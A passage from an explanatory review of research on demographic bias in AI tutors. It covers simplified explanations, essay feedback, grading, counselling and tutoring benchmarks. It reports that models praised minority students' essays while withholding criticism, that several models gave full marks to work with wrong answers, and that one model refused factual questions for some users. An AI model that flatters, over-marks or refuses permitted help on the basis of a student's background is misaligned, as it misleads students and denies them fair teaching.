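*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to whole profiles instead of single labels. Each Indian profile combined caste, income, type of college, location, school board, gender, disability and the language in which the student was taught at school. American profiles replaced the items specific to India with race and type of school. The researchers drew 100 profiles for each country and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5-32B and GPT-OSS 20B with problems from a standard mathematics benchmark and India's engineering entrance examination. They asked for an explanation suited to the student's "background and learning level", but gave no information about the student's past work.

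Income had a significant effect in all four models and both countries. On the entrance examination problems, GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged grade 11.11 (in American school years) for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones. For American students, the averages were 11.23 and 10.62. Both gaps are about half a school year. Caste and race made no significant difference in most conditions after the researchers corrected for the large number of comparisons. Ramsden counted social class as part of culture, and in these results class changes a model's explanations more reliably than ethnicity does.

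Disadvantages also added up, with a gap of 2.55 grade levels between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles. This was the largest gap among many comparisons, so the gap for a typical student would be much smaller.

The results for medium of instruction are harder to interpret. On the mathematics benchmark, the most complex 10% of explanations all went to profiles educated in English, which made up only 63 of the 100 profiles. Gupta and colleagues call the effect of medium of instruction the largest single effect in India. However, the standardised effects they report for it (0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations) are mostly smaller than those for income (0.21 to 0.81). The effect was not significant for GPT-4o. They also report a gap of over 2.6 grades between Hindi-medium and English-medium students at the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), which is larger than their headline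 maximum. Models probably write more simply for students who went to school in Hindi, but the size of the effect is unclear.

The IIT students are a good test of the defence that models use a student's background only to estimate ability. The institutes admit students through one of the most competitive examinations in the world, so telling a model that a student attends one gives it strong evidence of ability in mathematics and physics. Even so, IIT students from disadvantaged castes with low or middle incomes received explanations about 0.9 grades simpler than those for their privileged classmates.

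### What a readability score can show

Gupta and colleagues, like Weissburg and colleagues, measured difficulty by averaging three readability indices. The best known, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, is:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The other two, the Gunning Fog and Coleman-Liau indices, also combine sentence length with a measure of how long or complex the words are. None of the three measures meaning. If an editor split every twenty-word sentence of an explanation into two ten-word sentences and changed nothing else, the Flesch-Kincaid score would fall by 3.9 grades and the average of the three by about 3.1, which is more than the gap between the most and least privileged profiles.

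The indices are still useful for finding a pattern. They score every text the same way, are easy to run on thousands of explanations, and follow the intended level. When Weissburg and colleagues asked for explanations for a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and an expert, the scores were roughly 7, 10, 13, 17 and 20. A consistent gap between rich and poor students is therefore a real difference in how the model writes to them. It doesn't establish a difference in how well the model teaches them, and Gupta and colleagues state that they make no claim about which level is best.

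In one example from *Compounding Disadvantage*, Qwen explained the same circuit, a lamp and a capacitor on an alternating supply, to two Indian students. The explanation for a high-income student at an IIT assumed a solid grasp of physics and went straight to the calculation, in prose that scored 18.66. The explanation for a disabled, low-income student at a state college was introduced as using simple language and began with what a capacitor and a phase angle are. It scored 8.42 and used so much of the permitted length on the basics that it covered less of the solution.

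The second student was clearly worse off because the explanation did not get as far, although the researchers set the length limit. In other respects the simpler text may be better. Anyone who had forgotten what a phase angle is would learn more from it, and graduate-level prose is no advantage in itself. Both versions wrongly find the voltage across the capacitor by subtracting the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200. In an alternating-current circuit these voltages peak at different moments, and the correct figure is about 173 volts. A physics teacher would notice this mistake at once, but the readability indices, which rated the two texts ten grades apart, do not detect such errors.

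### Comments on the same essay

Written feedback is a harder test of the guesswork defence because the model can read the student's work. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B to comment as an English teacher would on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half the essays were about compulsory community service and half were about the "Face on Mars", a hill that looks like a face in an old photograph. The basic prompt gave no information about the student. Other versions added one sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American", "The student is White" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class".

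Tan and colleagues compared the two sets of feedback by calculating a log-odds ratio for each word. Suppose "spelling" appears 200 times in 100,000 words of feedback for English learners and 100 times in 100,000 words for students with no label. The odds of meeting the word are about twice as high in the first set, and the logarithm of that ratio is about 0.69. Dividing this logarithm by its statistical uncertainty, about 0.12 for these counts, gives a z-score of 5.7, far above the usual cut-off of 1.96. If the word had appeared only twice and once, the ratio would be the same but the z-score would be about 0.6, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They used a refined version of this calculation that gives more stable estimates for rare words. For each label, they kept the 20 most distinctive words shared by more than one model.

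They then calculated what percentage of the words in the feedback were on the label's list, excluding common words like "the" and words from the essay topic.

| Label | Some words that became more common | Some words that became rarer | Listed words with no label | Change with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English language learner | spelling, verb, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning | 4.9% | +3.8 points |
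| Learning disability | help, easier, simpler | reasoning, analysis, specific | 3.3% | +3.3 points |
| Black | powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear | 1.0% | +1.9 points |
| Hispanic | family, cultural, English | evidence, claim, reasoning | 1.7% | +2.0 points |
| Asian | culture, respect, academic | evidence, claim, unclear | 2.4% | +1.4 points |
| Female | love, empathy, feel | why, explain, data | 6.1% | +0.6 points |
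| Unmotivated | let's, why, explain | nuanced, structure, formal | 5.8% | +4.3 points |

When a student was described as an English learner, the share of listed words in the feedback rose from about 5% to nearly 9%. For a student described as Black, the share almost tripled from a very low base. These increases are partly built into the method, because words were listed for being more common under that label. The z-scores already establish that the feedback shifts, and these figures are better used as evidence of how large the shift is.

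GPT-4o reminded English learners that capitalising "I" is an important rule of English grammar, and advised an Asian student to capitalise it "to show self-respect". GPT-3.5 wrote to a girl about the benefits of community service for "girls like us". White students, by contrast, were often told to drop the first person and give more evidence from the article, which is ordinary and useful advice on a persuasive essay.

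Tan and colleagues identify two biases here that psychologists had already documented in human teachers. Positive feedback bias is excessive praise for students from minority groups. Feedback withholding bias is a reluctance to criticise their work, often for fear of seeming racist. In the feedback for Black students, "great", "excellent" and "powerful" were more common, and "unclear", "evidence" and "claim" were less common. The student gets a pleasant comment and may well feel respected, but is not told what is wrong with the argument.

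Mei Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit", and recent evidence from human teachers fits this. *New study finds that asking teachers to set high expectations leads to...* (Evaristo, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 American elementary and middle school teachers. A short prompt asking for "wise feedback", which combines high standards with confidence that the student can meet them, made the teachers' comments more specific. It also brought out small differences by race and gender in what they wrote about students' ability and effort in mathematics. The teacher feedback that a model would replace is therefore not neutral either, but a popular model can repeat in thousands of classrooms a bias that one teacher would bring to a single class.

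Such a bias is hard to see from a single comment, because a teacher who reads one student's feedback has nothing to compare it with. Education Week (2026) illustrated the study with a high achiever who is told that she has made "a compelling argument" and should consider counterarguments, and a struggling writer who gets only spelling corrections and a suggested rewrite of one sentence. In *Marked Pedagogies*, however, that praise comes from Llama 3.3 and the examples of spelling corrections come from GPT-4o, so the contrast partly reflects different models. The evidence for the bias comes from word counts across hundreds of essays.

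Labels describing the student often changed the feedback about ten times as much as the student's real characteristics or the quality of the essay did. When Tan and colleagues replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, some of the same wording appeared, but there was much less of it and the effects were less consistent. Even the label "White" slightly increased the use of words associated with Black and Hispanic students, so any mention of race seems to make a model write about identity.

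The claim that some students got less criticism is based on these word lists and on example comments, not on a count of criticisms. No student read the feedback, so nobody knows how much it would have affected a second draft.

### Marks for the same work

Scores are easier to compare than written feedback because each score is a single number. Melissa Warr, Nicole Oster and Roger Isaac gave ChatGPT identical passages of student writing with different descriptions of the writer. Mishra (2023) reports in *BAIS* that scores did not differ significantly between students described as Black and as White, but clear gaps appeared when the description only implied race, through family income or type of school. In an example from NMSU, the New Mexico university where Warr works, the same passage scored lower when the student was described as attending an "inner-city public school" rather than an "elite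 private school".

This is roughly what one would expect if developers had trained the model to be careful with the word "Black" but not with other details associated with it. Results for the word itself are inconsistent, though. In an early test that Mishra (2024) describes in *Racist or just biased?*, ChatGPT 3.5 gave higher scores to students described as Black. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), by contrast, ChatGPT scored a third-grade essay higher with the label "White". That demonstration used only one essay, so it shows that such a gap can occur but not how often. After a test comparing fans of rap and classical music, Mishra had first concluded that AI was racist, but later wondered whether that was confirmation bias.

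Warr then turned to mathematics, where the same mistake should lose the same marks whoever makes it. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a conference paper from April 2026, compares two sets of problems with identical numbers and mistakes. One set mentions Whole Foods, a Tesla and violin recitals, and the other mentions Dollar General, a pickup truck and quinceañeras (Latin American fifteenth-birthday parties). Eight models marked each set 30 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the poorer student about 10 points less out of 100, and GPT-4 Turbo gave about 2 points less. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference, and the other five models showed no difference.

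Those five gave full marks to work with a third of its answers wrong, so they are not examples of fair grading. Warr's *GenAI and Equity* reports averages across all the models of 97.23 for the richer student and 95.82 for the poorer one, when both deserved 67. The difference between the students is small compared with the roughly 30 points each received for wrong answers. A paired-profile test can detect only unequal treatment, so it misses marks that are inflated equally for both students, as they were here. The quinceañeras suggest ethnicity as well as income, so the test cannot separate the effects of the two.

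### Newer models and bias in both directions

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) studied school counselling using the most recent models in this research: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, two DeepSeek v3.2 models, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini Flash 3.5. Each model played an experienced counsellor, read a short description of a student, and answered questions about the student's potential or best next step by choosing one of four options. The researchers compared 14 descriptions with a plain "a student" and collected 243,000 answers.

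Class again had the most consistent effect. When given only the label, the models rated the likely futures of low-income students 0.59 points below those of the unlabelled student on a four-point scale, and those of affluent students 0.39 points above. The effects of race varied by group. College recommendations for African American girls were 0.37 points more ambitious than those for the unlabelled student, the reverse of what studies of human teachers usually find. Asian students also did better, while Hispanic boys and students from immigrant families did worse in decisions about gifted programmes. Adamczyk and colleagues suspect that training against bias has overcorrected in places.

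A higher rating does not necessarily help a student. If a counsellor recommends a demanding course because of a student's race instead of her record, she may get a chance that others wrongly denied her, or she may struggle in a course she was not ready for. The excess praise in *Marked Pedagogies* also looks favourable, but it comes with less substantive criticism.

The counselling study also gives some support to the guesswork defence, that models rely on labels when they lack other information. The average difference between a labelled and an unlabelled student was 0.19 points with vague descriptions, but 0.07 with concrete facts such as grades and attendance. This suggests that AI tutors could reduce bias by looking at a student's recent work before deciding how to pitch an explanation. This may not work for every model, since one of the DeepSeek models was as biased with average grades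 as without them.

GPT-5.2 did best, with a significant difference for only one of the 14 groups, working-class students. This is only weak evidence against Tan and colleagues' view that better models will not solve the problem by themselves, because choosing a letter from A to D is very different from writing comments on an essay. The multiple-choice task also resembles the explicit tests that, according to Bai and colleagues, models can pass while still forming biased associations. GPT-5.2 might therefore treat every group alike as a counsellor but still give English learners feedback mostly about verbs.

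None of these studies checked whether current AI tutors show the same differences. The models in *Marked Pedagogies* and most of those in *Compounding Disadvantage* date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-5.2 also has successors. None of the experiments covered Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and the only Anthropic model with a result here, Claude Haiku 3, only marked arithmetic. The researchers also wrote their own short prompts instead of testing finished products, whose system prompts might reduce or increase the differences.

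### When a difference is justified

Tan and colleagues do not want every student to get identical feedback. They say adapting to a student may be better than "blindness", provided the tool's makers are open about how it adapts. Weissburg and colleagues likewise leave open where accommodation ends and stereotyping begins. It can help to separate the wording of the tutor's help from the thinking it asks of the student. Wording can change a great deal without harm, but a tutor needs much better grounds than a label to ask one student for less reasoning than another.

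Suppose an English learner writes about the Face on Mars, "The picture show is only a hill because the shadows." One tutor corrects the verb and adds the missing "it". Another asks how shadows could make a hill look like a face, tells her to find one sentence in the article that helps answer this, and then corrects the verb. If the second tutor uses short sentences and common words, its reply will score at a low reading level, even though it requires as much thought as the feedback her classmates get. The first tutor's corrections are accurate and she needs them, but they leave out the part of the lesson about arguing from evidence.

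Some teachers would defend the first tutor because English learners need to learn English, schools set language goals for them, and a student who gets ten comments at once may act on none of them. These are good reasons to include language help in the feedback, but they do not justify leaving out everything else. A school could require every set of feedback to include at least one comment on the claim or the evidence, however many language errors there are. This would extend the rule for adapted explanations, which must keep the learning goal and the steps of reasoning, to feedback.

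The same distinction separates cases that *Marked Pedagogies* groups together. The paper lists unmotivated students among those who got more praise and less criticism. But "why", "how" and "explain" all became more common in the feedback to these students, and a typical comment called the essay an interesting start and then asked for evidence from the article. That seems a good way to respond to an unmotivated student. Feedback to girls also became friendlier, but it used "why" and "explain" less often, so it withheld questions and offered warmth instead.

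The label "learning disability" needs more care because it covers so many conditions. A student with dyslexia may welcome short sentences in the tutor's comments. But the models also told students given this label to shorten and simplify their own writing, which lowers the goal instead of helping them reach it. A student who struggles with arithmetic may need neither the short sentences nor the advice.

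The source of the tutor's information also matters. A school's record that a student arrived in the country in September and reads English slowly is a reason to use plainer English with her. The label "Hispanic" is not a reason to do so, though the models corrected the English of Hispanic students much as they did that of English learners. Hindi-medium education is a weaker reason than the school's record. It is a fact about language, but a student who has since spent three years on an engineering degree taught in English may need no help. Income is no reason to simplify the language of a physics explanation. Removing such labels from the prompt would remove the stated cue but would also hide facts that sometimes help.

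Even a well-founded guess about a student can be wrong, so the student needs an easy way to correct it. Gupta and colleagues recommend that educational tools offer explanations at several levels and let learners choose. Some students would always pick the easiest level, and a few would avoid it out of pride. A tutor could avoid most of these problems by giving everyone the same full explanation first and offering a plainer version of the same steps to anyone who asks, including a student at an elite college who has forgotten what a phase angle is.

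## How a student's background changes help during a tutoring conversation

A tutor that comments on a finished essay decides only once what to say. In a conversation, it decides after every message whether to point out a mistake and how gently, whether to ask a question or give the answer, and how much work to leave for the student. Small differences in how it treats students from different backgrounds could build up over these decisions. They could also fade, because the tutor soon learns more about the student from her replies than from a label for her background.

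*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) applies a paired-profile test to whole conversations. Its main finding is that a student's first language and immigration background change the tutor's help more than gender or income do. The paper's tables only partly support this. They show more clearly that each model has its own pattern.

### Building and scoring the conversations

The maths questions come from SocraTeach, which contains multi-step problems with sample tutoring dialogues. Zhao and colleagues kept a problem only if its sample dialogue had at least four exchanges and two student mistakes, the student recovered after the last mistake, and the tutor never gave the answer away. That left 907 of 35,151 problems. They added 500 physics and 500 chemistry questions from SciQ, a multiple-choice science dataset. Many of these ask for a term, such as the name for the bouncing of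 sand grains that moves a dune. Any difference between the maths and science results may therefore reflect the type of question more than the subject.

A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, plays the student in every conversation. Its prompt describes a struggling, unmotivated teenager who makes frequent mistakes, gives up early and often asks for the answer. In the main experiment only the tutor learns the student's background, from a stated cue such as "This is a Grade 9 female student taking a math class." There are nine versions of this cue:

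- female or male
- native-born or immigrant
- first language English or another language
- low-income, middle-class or high-income family

The student's prompt stays the same throughout.

Five models act as the tutor. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B are small general-purpose models, and TutorRL-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained further to teach. DeepSeek-R1-70B is a larger Llama model trained to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. GPT-5-mini is a smaller, cheaper version of OpenAI's GPT-5. None is among today's strongest models, but Education Week lists Llama 3.1 8B among the models commonly used in school products such as MagicSchool. Each conversation ends when the tutor states or confirms the answer, or after ten turns. The four open models each held about 17,000 conversations. GPT-5-mini costs more to run, so it got only 272 maths questions and 150 in each science.

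An LLM judge, meaning a language model that scores another model's output against a written rubric, then labels each of the tutor's turns on five behaviours:

| Behaviour | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Mistake recognition | The tutor responds to the student's specific error |
| Answer leakage | The tutor gives away the answer or a key step |
| Scaffolding | The tutor asks a concrete sub-question and does not answer it itself |
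| Actionability | The turn ends with real work for the student to do |
| Corrective tone | The tutor softens its correction |

Software also calculates the number of tutor turns, the average number of words in each, the share of turns with a question mark, and the ratio of the tutor's words to the student's. No value of these measures is better than another, but a consistent difference between groups would be evidence that doesn't depend on the judge.

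In one sample conversation, Qwen2.5-7B, acting as the tutor, asks what phase water is in when its properties lie between those of a gas and a liquid. The student says liquid. The tutor calls this a good start and asks what happens to the boundary between gas and liquid as temperature and pressure rise. This reply earns full credit. A few turns later, the student half-remembers the word "supercritical". The tutor supplies the full term, asks why the state has that name, and answers the question in the next sentence. Human annotators marked this last turn as giving away the answer and leaving the student nothing to do.

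### The effect size

For each question, Zhao and colleagues subtract one group's score from the other's. Suppose a tutor provides scaffolding in 80 per cent of its turns when told that the student's first language is English, and in 60 per cent when told that it is another language. The difference for that question is +0.2. They rank the differences by size, ignoring the sign, and add up the ranks of the positive differences (W+) and of the negative ones (W−). The effect size is:

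r = (W+ − W−) / (W+ + W−)

Six questions are enough to show the calculation, although the benchmark requires at least 15:

| Difference | −0.05 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The positive differences have ranks 2, 3, 5 and 6, so W+ is 16. The negative ones have ranks 1 and 4, so W− is 5. The effect size is (16 − 5)/21, or 0.52. It would be 1 if every difference favoured the first group and 0 if the two rank sums were equal. Zhao and colleagues treat 0.10 in either direction as large enough to matter in practice. At that value, the rank total is split 55 to 45 per cent between differences favouring one group and those favouring the other.

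The effect size mostly measures how consistently a tutor favours one group, rather than by how much. If every difference in the example were a tenth as large, r would still be 0.52, though hardly any student would notice. Questions on which both groups got the same score add nothing to W+ or W−, so a tutor could treat the groups identically on 450 of 500 questions and still have a high r because of the other 50. Zhao and colleagues report r but not the underlying rates, so a reader can't work out how much scaffolding any group lost.

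### Which backgrounds made a difference

To summarise a tutor's response to one kind of background, Zhao and colleagues drop the sign of r and average it over the five judged behaviours. This gives 60 figures, one for each combination of tutor, subject and background, and 25 of them reach 0.10. Averaging their figures again, over tutors and subjects, gives this comparison:

| Background | Average, all five tutors | Average without DeepSeek-R1-70B | Largest single figure |
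|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.281 (DeepSeek-R1-70B, physics) |
| Income | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.184 (GPT-5-mini, physics) |
| Immigration | 0.097 | 0.081 | 0.216 (DeepSeek-R1-70B, physics) |
| Gender | 0.084 | 0.098 | 0.193 (GPT-5-mini, physics) |

The main finding depends mostly on the largest individual figures, two of which come from DeepSeek-R1-70B in physics. Across all the tutors, income ranks slightly ahead of immigration. Without DeepSeek-R1-70B, first language and income tie, and immigration falls to last place. The results therefore resemble those of Weissburg et al. and Gupta et al., who found that income had the most consistent effect on written explanations, more closely than they first appear to. It would be rash to tell a school that first language matters more than family income in tutoring conversations generally, although it clearly does for DeepSeek-R1-70B.

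Some tutors were affected by more kinds of background than others. Only one of Llama 3.1 8B's 12 figures was above 0.10, compared with seven of Qwen2.5-7B's. Zhao and colleagues conclude that capability and fairness are largely unrelated, and describe Llama 3.1 8B as the smallest model and the most consistent. Two of the other tutors are slightly smaller, however, and the benchmark paper does not report how well any of the five taught. Five models are also very few for a general claim about capability.

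Mistake recognition had the largest gaps of the five behaviours, averaging about 0.15, followed by corrective tone at about 0.12. The other three averaged about 0.08. In maths, tone hardly varied with background, while gaps in scaffolding and actionability reached 0.144 and 0.169. In chemistry and physics, the gap in tone exceeded 0.10 for every tutor. A gap in mistake recognition is probably the most serious, because a student whose error goes unnoticed will build the next step on it.

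Concrete facts about a student weakened the effect of labels in the counselling study by Adamczyk and colleagues. A tutor gets such facts from the student's answers, but the gaps in EduFair-Bench suggest that they aren't always enough to remove the effect. EduFair-Bench scores whole conversations, so its results don't show whether a label's influence weakens after the first few turns.

### Who gained, and how much is chance

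The averages ignore the sign of r, so they don't show which group got better help, or whether either group did. DeepSeek-R1-70B's average of 0.281 for first language in physics includes −0.63 for mistake recognition, +0.23 for scaffolding and +0.24 for actionability. The tutor therefore recognised mistakes more consistently for one group and gave the other more sub-questions and clearer next steps. The appendix includes the signs but doesn't specify which group comes first in each comparison. For income, it gives only one figure per behaviour, although the three income levels could be compared in three pairs.

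Dropping the sign also makes the average positive for a tutor that ignores background completely. A model's word choice is partly random, so two conversations about the same question will still differ a little. Some values of r will be slightly positive and others slightly negative, and they will average about zero only if the minus signs are kept.

The statistics of ranks imply that an unbiased tutor would have an average absolute r of about 0.04 by chance if 500 questions all produced some difference. With 150 questions, the figure is about 0.075. If only about 70 of those 150 questions produce a difference, it is about 0.10, which is the threshold Zhao and colleagues use for a meaningful gap. They don't report a chance baseline. GPT-5-mini's maths figures, which run from 0.048 to 0.080 on 272 questions, are roughly what chance would produce. DeepSeek-R1-70B's 0.281 is much too large to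 be due to chance unless very few of its 500 physics questions showed any difference.

The scores for tone and mistake recognition need particular caution. The judge scores these behaviours only when the student has just made a mistake, so their scores come from fewer turns than those for the other behaviours and are more affected by chance.

The confidence intervals in the appendix don't show which gaps are real, because their widths throughout the tables depend on the size of r and not on the number of questions. An interval from 150 questions should be about two and a half times as wide as one from 907, but Llama 3.1 8B's interval for an r of 0.096 in maths is exactly as wide as GPT-5-mini's for an r of 0.095 in chemistry. A better check would be to run the same description twice, say "immigrant" against "immigrant", and measure how large a gap appears by chance.

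### Training a model to teach

Comparing TutorRL-7B with Qwen2.5-7B is useful because TutorRL-7B is Qwen2.5-7B with further training in teaching. That training used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers typically reward AI tutors for behaviour such as scaffolding and withholding the answer, which a tutor can do while still treating groups of students differently.

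The gap between students with and without English as their first language grew in every subject, from 0.069 to 0.144 in maths, 0.114 to 0.177 in chemistry and 0.081 to 0.137 in physics. Zhao and colleagues say that this training "redistributes rather than removes bias". In physics, the gap in tone fell from 0.294 to 0.163, while the gap in mistake recognition rose from 0.150 to 0.212.

That description is fair, but it omits that the gaps for income and immigration shrank in all three subjects. The income gap in chemistry, for example, fell from 0.159 to 0.044. Averaged over all backgrounds and subjects, the gap fell by about a sixth. Still, a school with many students who are learning in a second language might prefer the untrained model on this measure. A single pair of models can't show whether other teaching-tuned models have the same weakness.

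### When the tutor knows only a name

In a further experiment, the tutor received one of four names (Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon) instead of a description. The average gap in teaching behaviours was about 0.07 in maths and chemistry but 0.14 in physics, where it was larger for every tutor. Zhao and colleagues do not explain why physics differs. Gaps in the four conversation measures were mostly smaller, so a teacher who compared only reply lengths might have missed the difference.

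Llama 3.1 8B was the most even-handed tutor when it was told the student's background outright, but it had the largest gap here, 0.205 in physics between students whose names differed in both gender and ethnicity. This is a good reason not to clear a model after one test. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit of decisions made by language models, found no demographic contrasts at the sensitivity it could achieve. However, its verdicts changed with the wording and position of material in the prompt, and it also cautions against reading the result as a certificate of fairness.

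Tan and colleagues found that names affected essay feedback much less than labels did. The EduFair-Bench results show no equally clear pattern. With GPT-5-mini, for instance, gender made slightly more difference in maths and chemistry when a name implied it than when it was stated, but much less in physics.

The experiment used only four names, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about ethnicity. Wei is a Chinese name and Ji-Yoon a Korean one, so switching between them changes whether the name is Chinese or Korean as well as the student's gender. Because each group had only one name, the experiment can't separate the effect of being an Asian boy from the effect of being called Wei. It also included no typically Black, Hispanic or South Asian names.

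### When the tutor has the wrong gender

The last experiment also gave the simulated student a gender, which sometimes differed from the one the tutor was given for that student. For example, a model might play a girl while the tutor was told the student was a boy. In 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gender gap was wider when the two didn't match. It rose from 0.073 to 0.238 for Qwen2.5-7B in maths, and from 0.165 to 0.290 for GPT-5-mini in physics. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that what the tutor is told about the student's gender is a major source of bias.

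The same result could also arise if a model playing a girl asks more questions, and so draws 5 points more scaffolding from any tutor, while a tutor that believes it is teaching a girl provides 4 points less. When the tutor's belief matches the gender the student plays, the effects nearly cancel and girls come out 1 point ahead. When they conflict, the student playing a girl gets 5 points more for her questions and the student playing a boy gets 4 points less because the tutor believes he is a girl, so the gap is 9 points. In this example, the student's behaviour matters slightly more than the tutor's belief. A direct test would keep the student's gender fixed and change only what the tutor believes. The main experiment comes closer to that, because its student has no stated gender.

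The finding may still matter in practice, since a school's records can be wrong and a tutor can misread a name. This experiment covered only gender, so it is unknown whether a mistaken belief about immigration or first language would have a similar effect.

### What the scores leave out

The tone score rewards tutors for softening corrections. In the sample conversation about water, the student wrongly guesses steam and the tutor begins its reply with "Exactly!" Both the judge and the human annotators gave this reply full marks for tone. The benchmark's definition of tone rules out falsely validating a mistake, but the rubric scores only whether the tutor cushioned the correction. If a tutor gave Black students the excess praise that Tan and colleagues found in essay feedback, this measure would count that praise in the tutor's favour.

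None of the five behaviours covers whether what the tutor says is true, which can also vary with a student's background. MIT News describes a study of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B in which a model refused to answer questions about anatomy, nuclear power and historical events for less-educated users from Iran or Russia, but answered the same questions correctly for other users. It also sometimes imitated broken English. A tutor that did this would fail a student even if its scaffolding were good.

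The categories are coarse, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. "Immigrant" covers both a refugee who has missed three years of school and the daughter of a transferred executive. Each conversation mentions only one part of a student's background, so the benchmark can't show whether disadvantages add up, as Gupta and colleagues found they did in explanations. No tutor taught a student without a background description, so if the immigrant and the native-born student get different help, it isn't clear whose help the label changed.

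A more basic limit is that the simulated student writes the same casual, fluent English whatever first language the tutor is told she has. This isolates the effect of that label, but it also means that a tutor is scored as biased even if its adaptations would help a real newcomer.

### An audit of a classroom product

In *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*, Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested LiveHint AI, a finished product that the American company Carnegie Learning built to guide students through problems from its own maths courses. They kept the tutoring system the same and changed the language model it ran on. Carnegie Learning's director of AI engineering describes the work in Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025).

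Simulated students sent AI tutors messages that differed only in signs of the student's background. Some messages added "I am Spanish", some switched from American to Indian English, and others contained typing errors and slang. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced, was more likely than other models to switch languages, for example to Spanish when a student mentioned Spain. It was also more likely to add explanation and use simpler words when a message contained typing errors or slang.

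Carnegie Learning's account loosely agrees with EduFair-Bench that the choice of model matters a great deal and that tutors respond strongly to cues about language. But the account gives no figures, and a switch into Spanish is a different kind of change from a missed mistake. The company also has an interest in how its product appears, although researchers from three universities worked on the audit.

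A student from Madrid who writes to the tutor in English may well want to learn maths in English, and a student who makes typing errors may just be using a phone. Carnegie Learning's director suggests leaving such choices to students or teachers where possible, for instance by letting a student pick another language instead of having the tutor switch automatically. That would also make the tutor's behaviour easier to predict when the company replaces the model.

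### Evidence from real students

Both audits used simulated students. Zhao and colleagues defend this partly on ethical grounds, because a test designed to expose biased teaching would subject real children to it. But simulated students can be poor substitutes, since they outperform real students in maths and reading and make different kinds of mistakes, according to research reported in *How AI Simulations Match Up to Real Students* (Sparks, 2025).

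*Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student–AI Tutor Dialogues* (2025) uses records of real tutoring, with 16,986 turns of conversation involving 261 undergraduates. Three language models labelled the students' emotions turn by turn, but the study did not examine how the tutor treated different groups.

The closest evidence on groups comes from marking. *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of...* compares real students' maths answers containing dialect features with versions rewritten in standard English. Small changes in the number of dialect features did not affect GPT models' scores, but changes to the prompt did. *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, by the tutoring organisation UPchieve, also reports no statistically significant racial bias in AI-generated scores in 2024, before the feature was offered to live users.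 But UPchieve found the models unreliable and sensitive to the wording of prompts, and suspected that they could pass tests for racism and still produce biased results. Both results are mildly reassuring about marks, but a mark is only one number at the end of a piece of work. A tutor could give two students the same mark after noticing only one student's mistakes.

Carnegie Learning has connected LiveHint AI to UpGrade, its system for running large randomised trials, and can measure how students' results change with different models and prompts. Comparing those results by first language or family income would show whether the gaps in EduFair-Bench affect what students learn. The company's account of the system includes no such comparison.

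## Cultural errors and stereotypes in generated problems and stories, and whether adapted material helps

An AI tutor also writes practice problems, worked examples and short stories. Localising this material means replacing names, money, places or customs with ones familiar to the students. This is easy for a problem about sharing sweets, which works just as well with other names, other sweets and another currency. Models localise fluently, but they make mistakes that a reader from outside the culture may miss. There is also less evidence than one might expect that localising helps students learn.

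### Why the setting of a problem matters

To solve a word problem, a student first has to picture the situation. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (Suchdev and Lovato, 2026) draws on older research to explain why an unfamiliar setting makes this harder. Working memory is limited, so effort spent on the setting leaves less for the mathematics. If a problem says that a class raised $84 at a bake sale, a student who has never heard of one has to work out who baked, who paid and whether the bakers kept the money. The paper also argues that a student who never recognises the people or places in word problems may conclude that they were written for someone else. Psychologists have linked this sense of not belonging to lower motivation and achievement.

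A 1979 experiment supports the point about mental work, at least for reading. Margaret Steffensen, Chitra Joag-Dev and Richard Anderson asked Indian and American adults to read two letters, one about an Indian wedding and one about an American wedding. Each group read the letter about its own country's wedding faster and remembered more of it.

Unfamiliar settings are not always a fault, since students go to school partly to learn about things they don't know from home. But an exercise on ratios is a poor place to introduce bake sales, and a teacher who wants a class to learn about them can explain them separately.

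The educator Zaretta Hammond, whose work Suchdev and Lovato use, separates surface culture, such as food, dress and names, from deep culture, such as unspoken norms and worldviews. Replacing brownies with samosas in a problem about a bake sale changes the surface culture, but the problem still assumes that schools raise money by asking parents to bake. That custom may be less familiar to a student in Lahore than brownies are.

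### An audit of adapted word problems

Suchdev and Lovato had three models adapt 60 problems from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 English word problems for school mathematics. They used the mid-2025 versions of Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. The prompt cast the model as an elementary school maths teacher in a particular country, with instructions to translate the problem and fit it to the students' cultural context, but it didn't specify what to change. The target languages were Hindi, Bengali and Punjabi for students in India, Sindhi and Urdu for those in Pakistan, and Sicilian and Italian for those in Italy.

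That produced 1,260 translations. Suchdev and Lovato identified 309 items in the English problems, such as names, foods, coins and school years, and followed each one into its 21 versions, which gave 6,489 changes to code. Each change got one of five labels:

- preserved, if the item stayed the same
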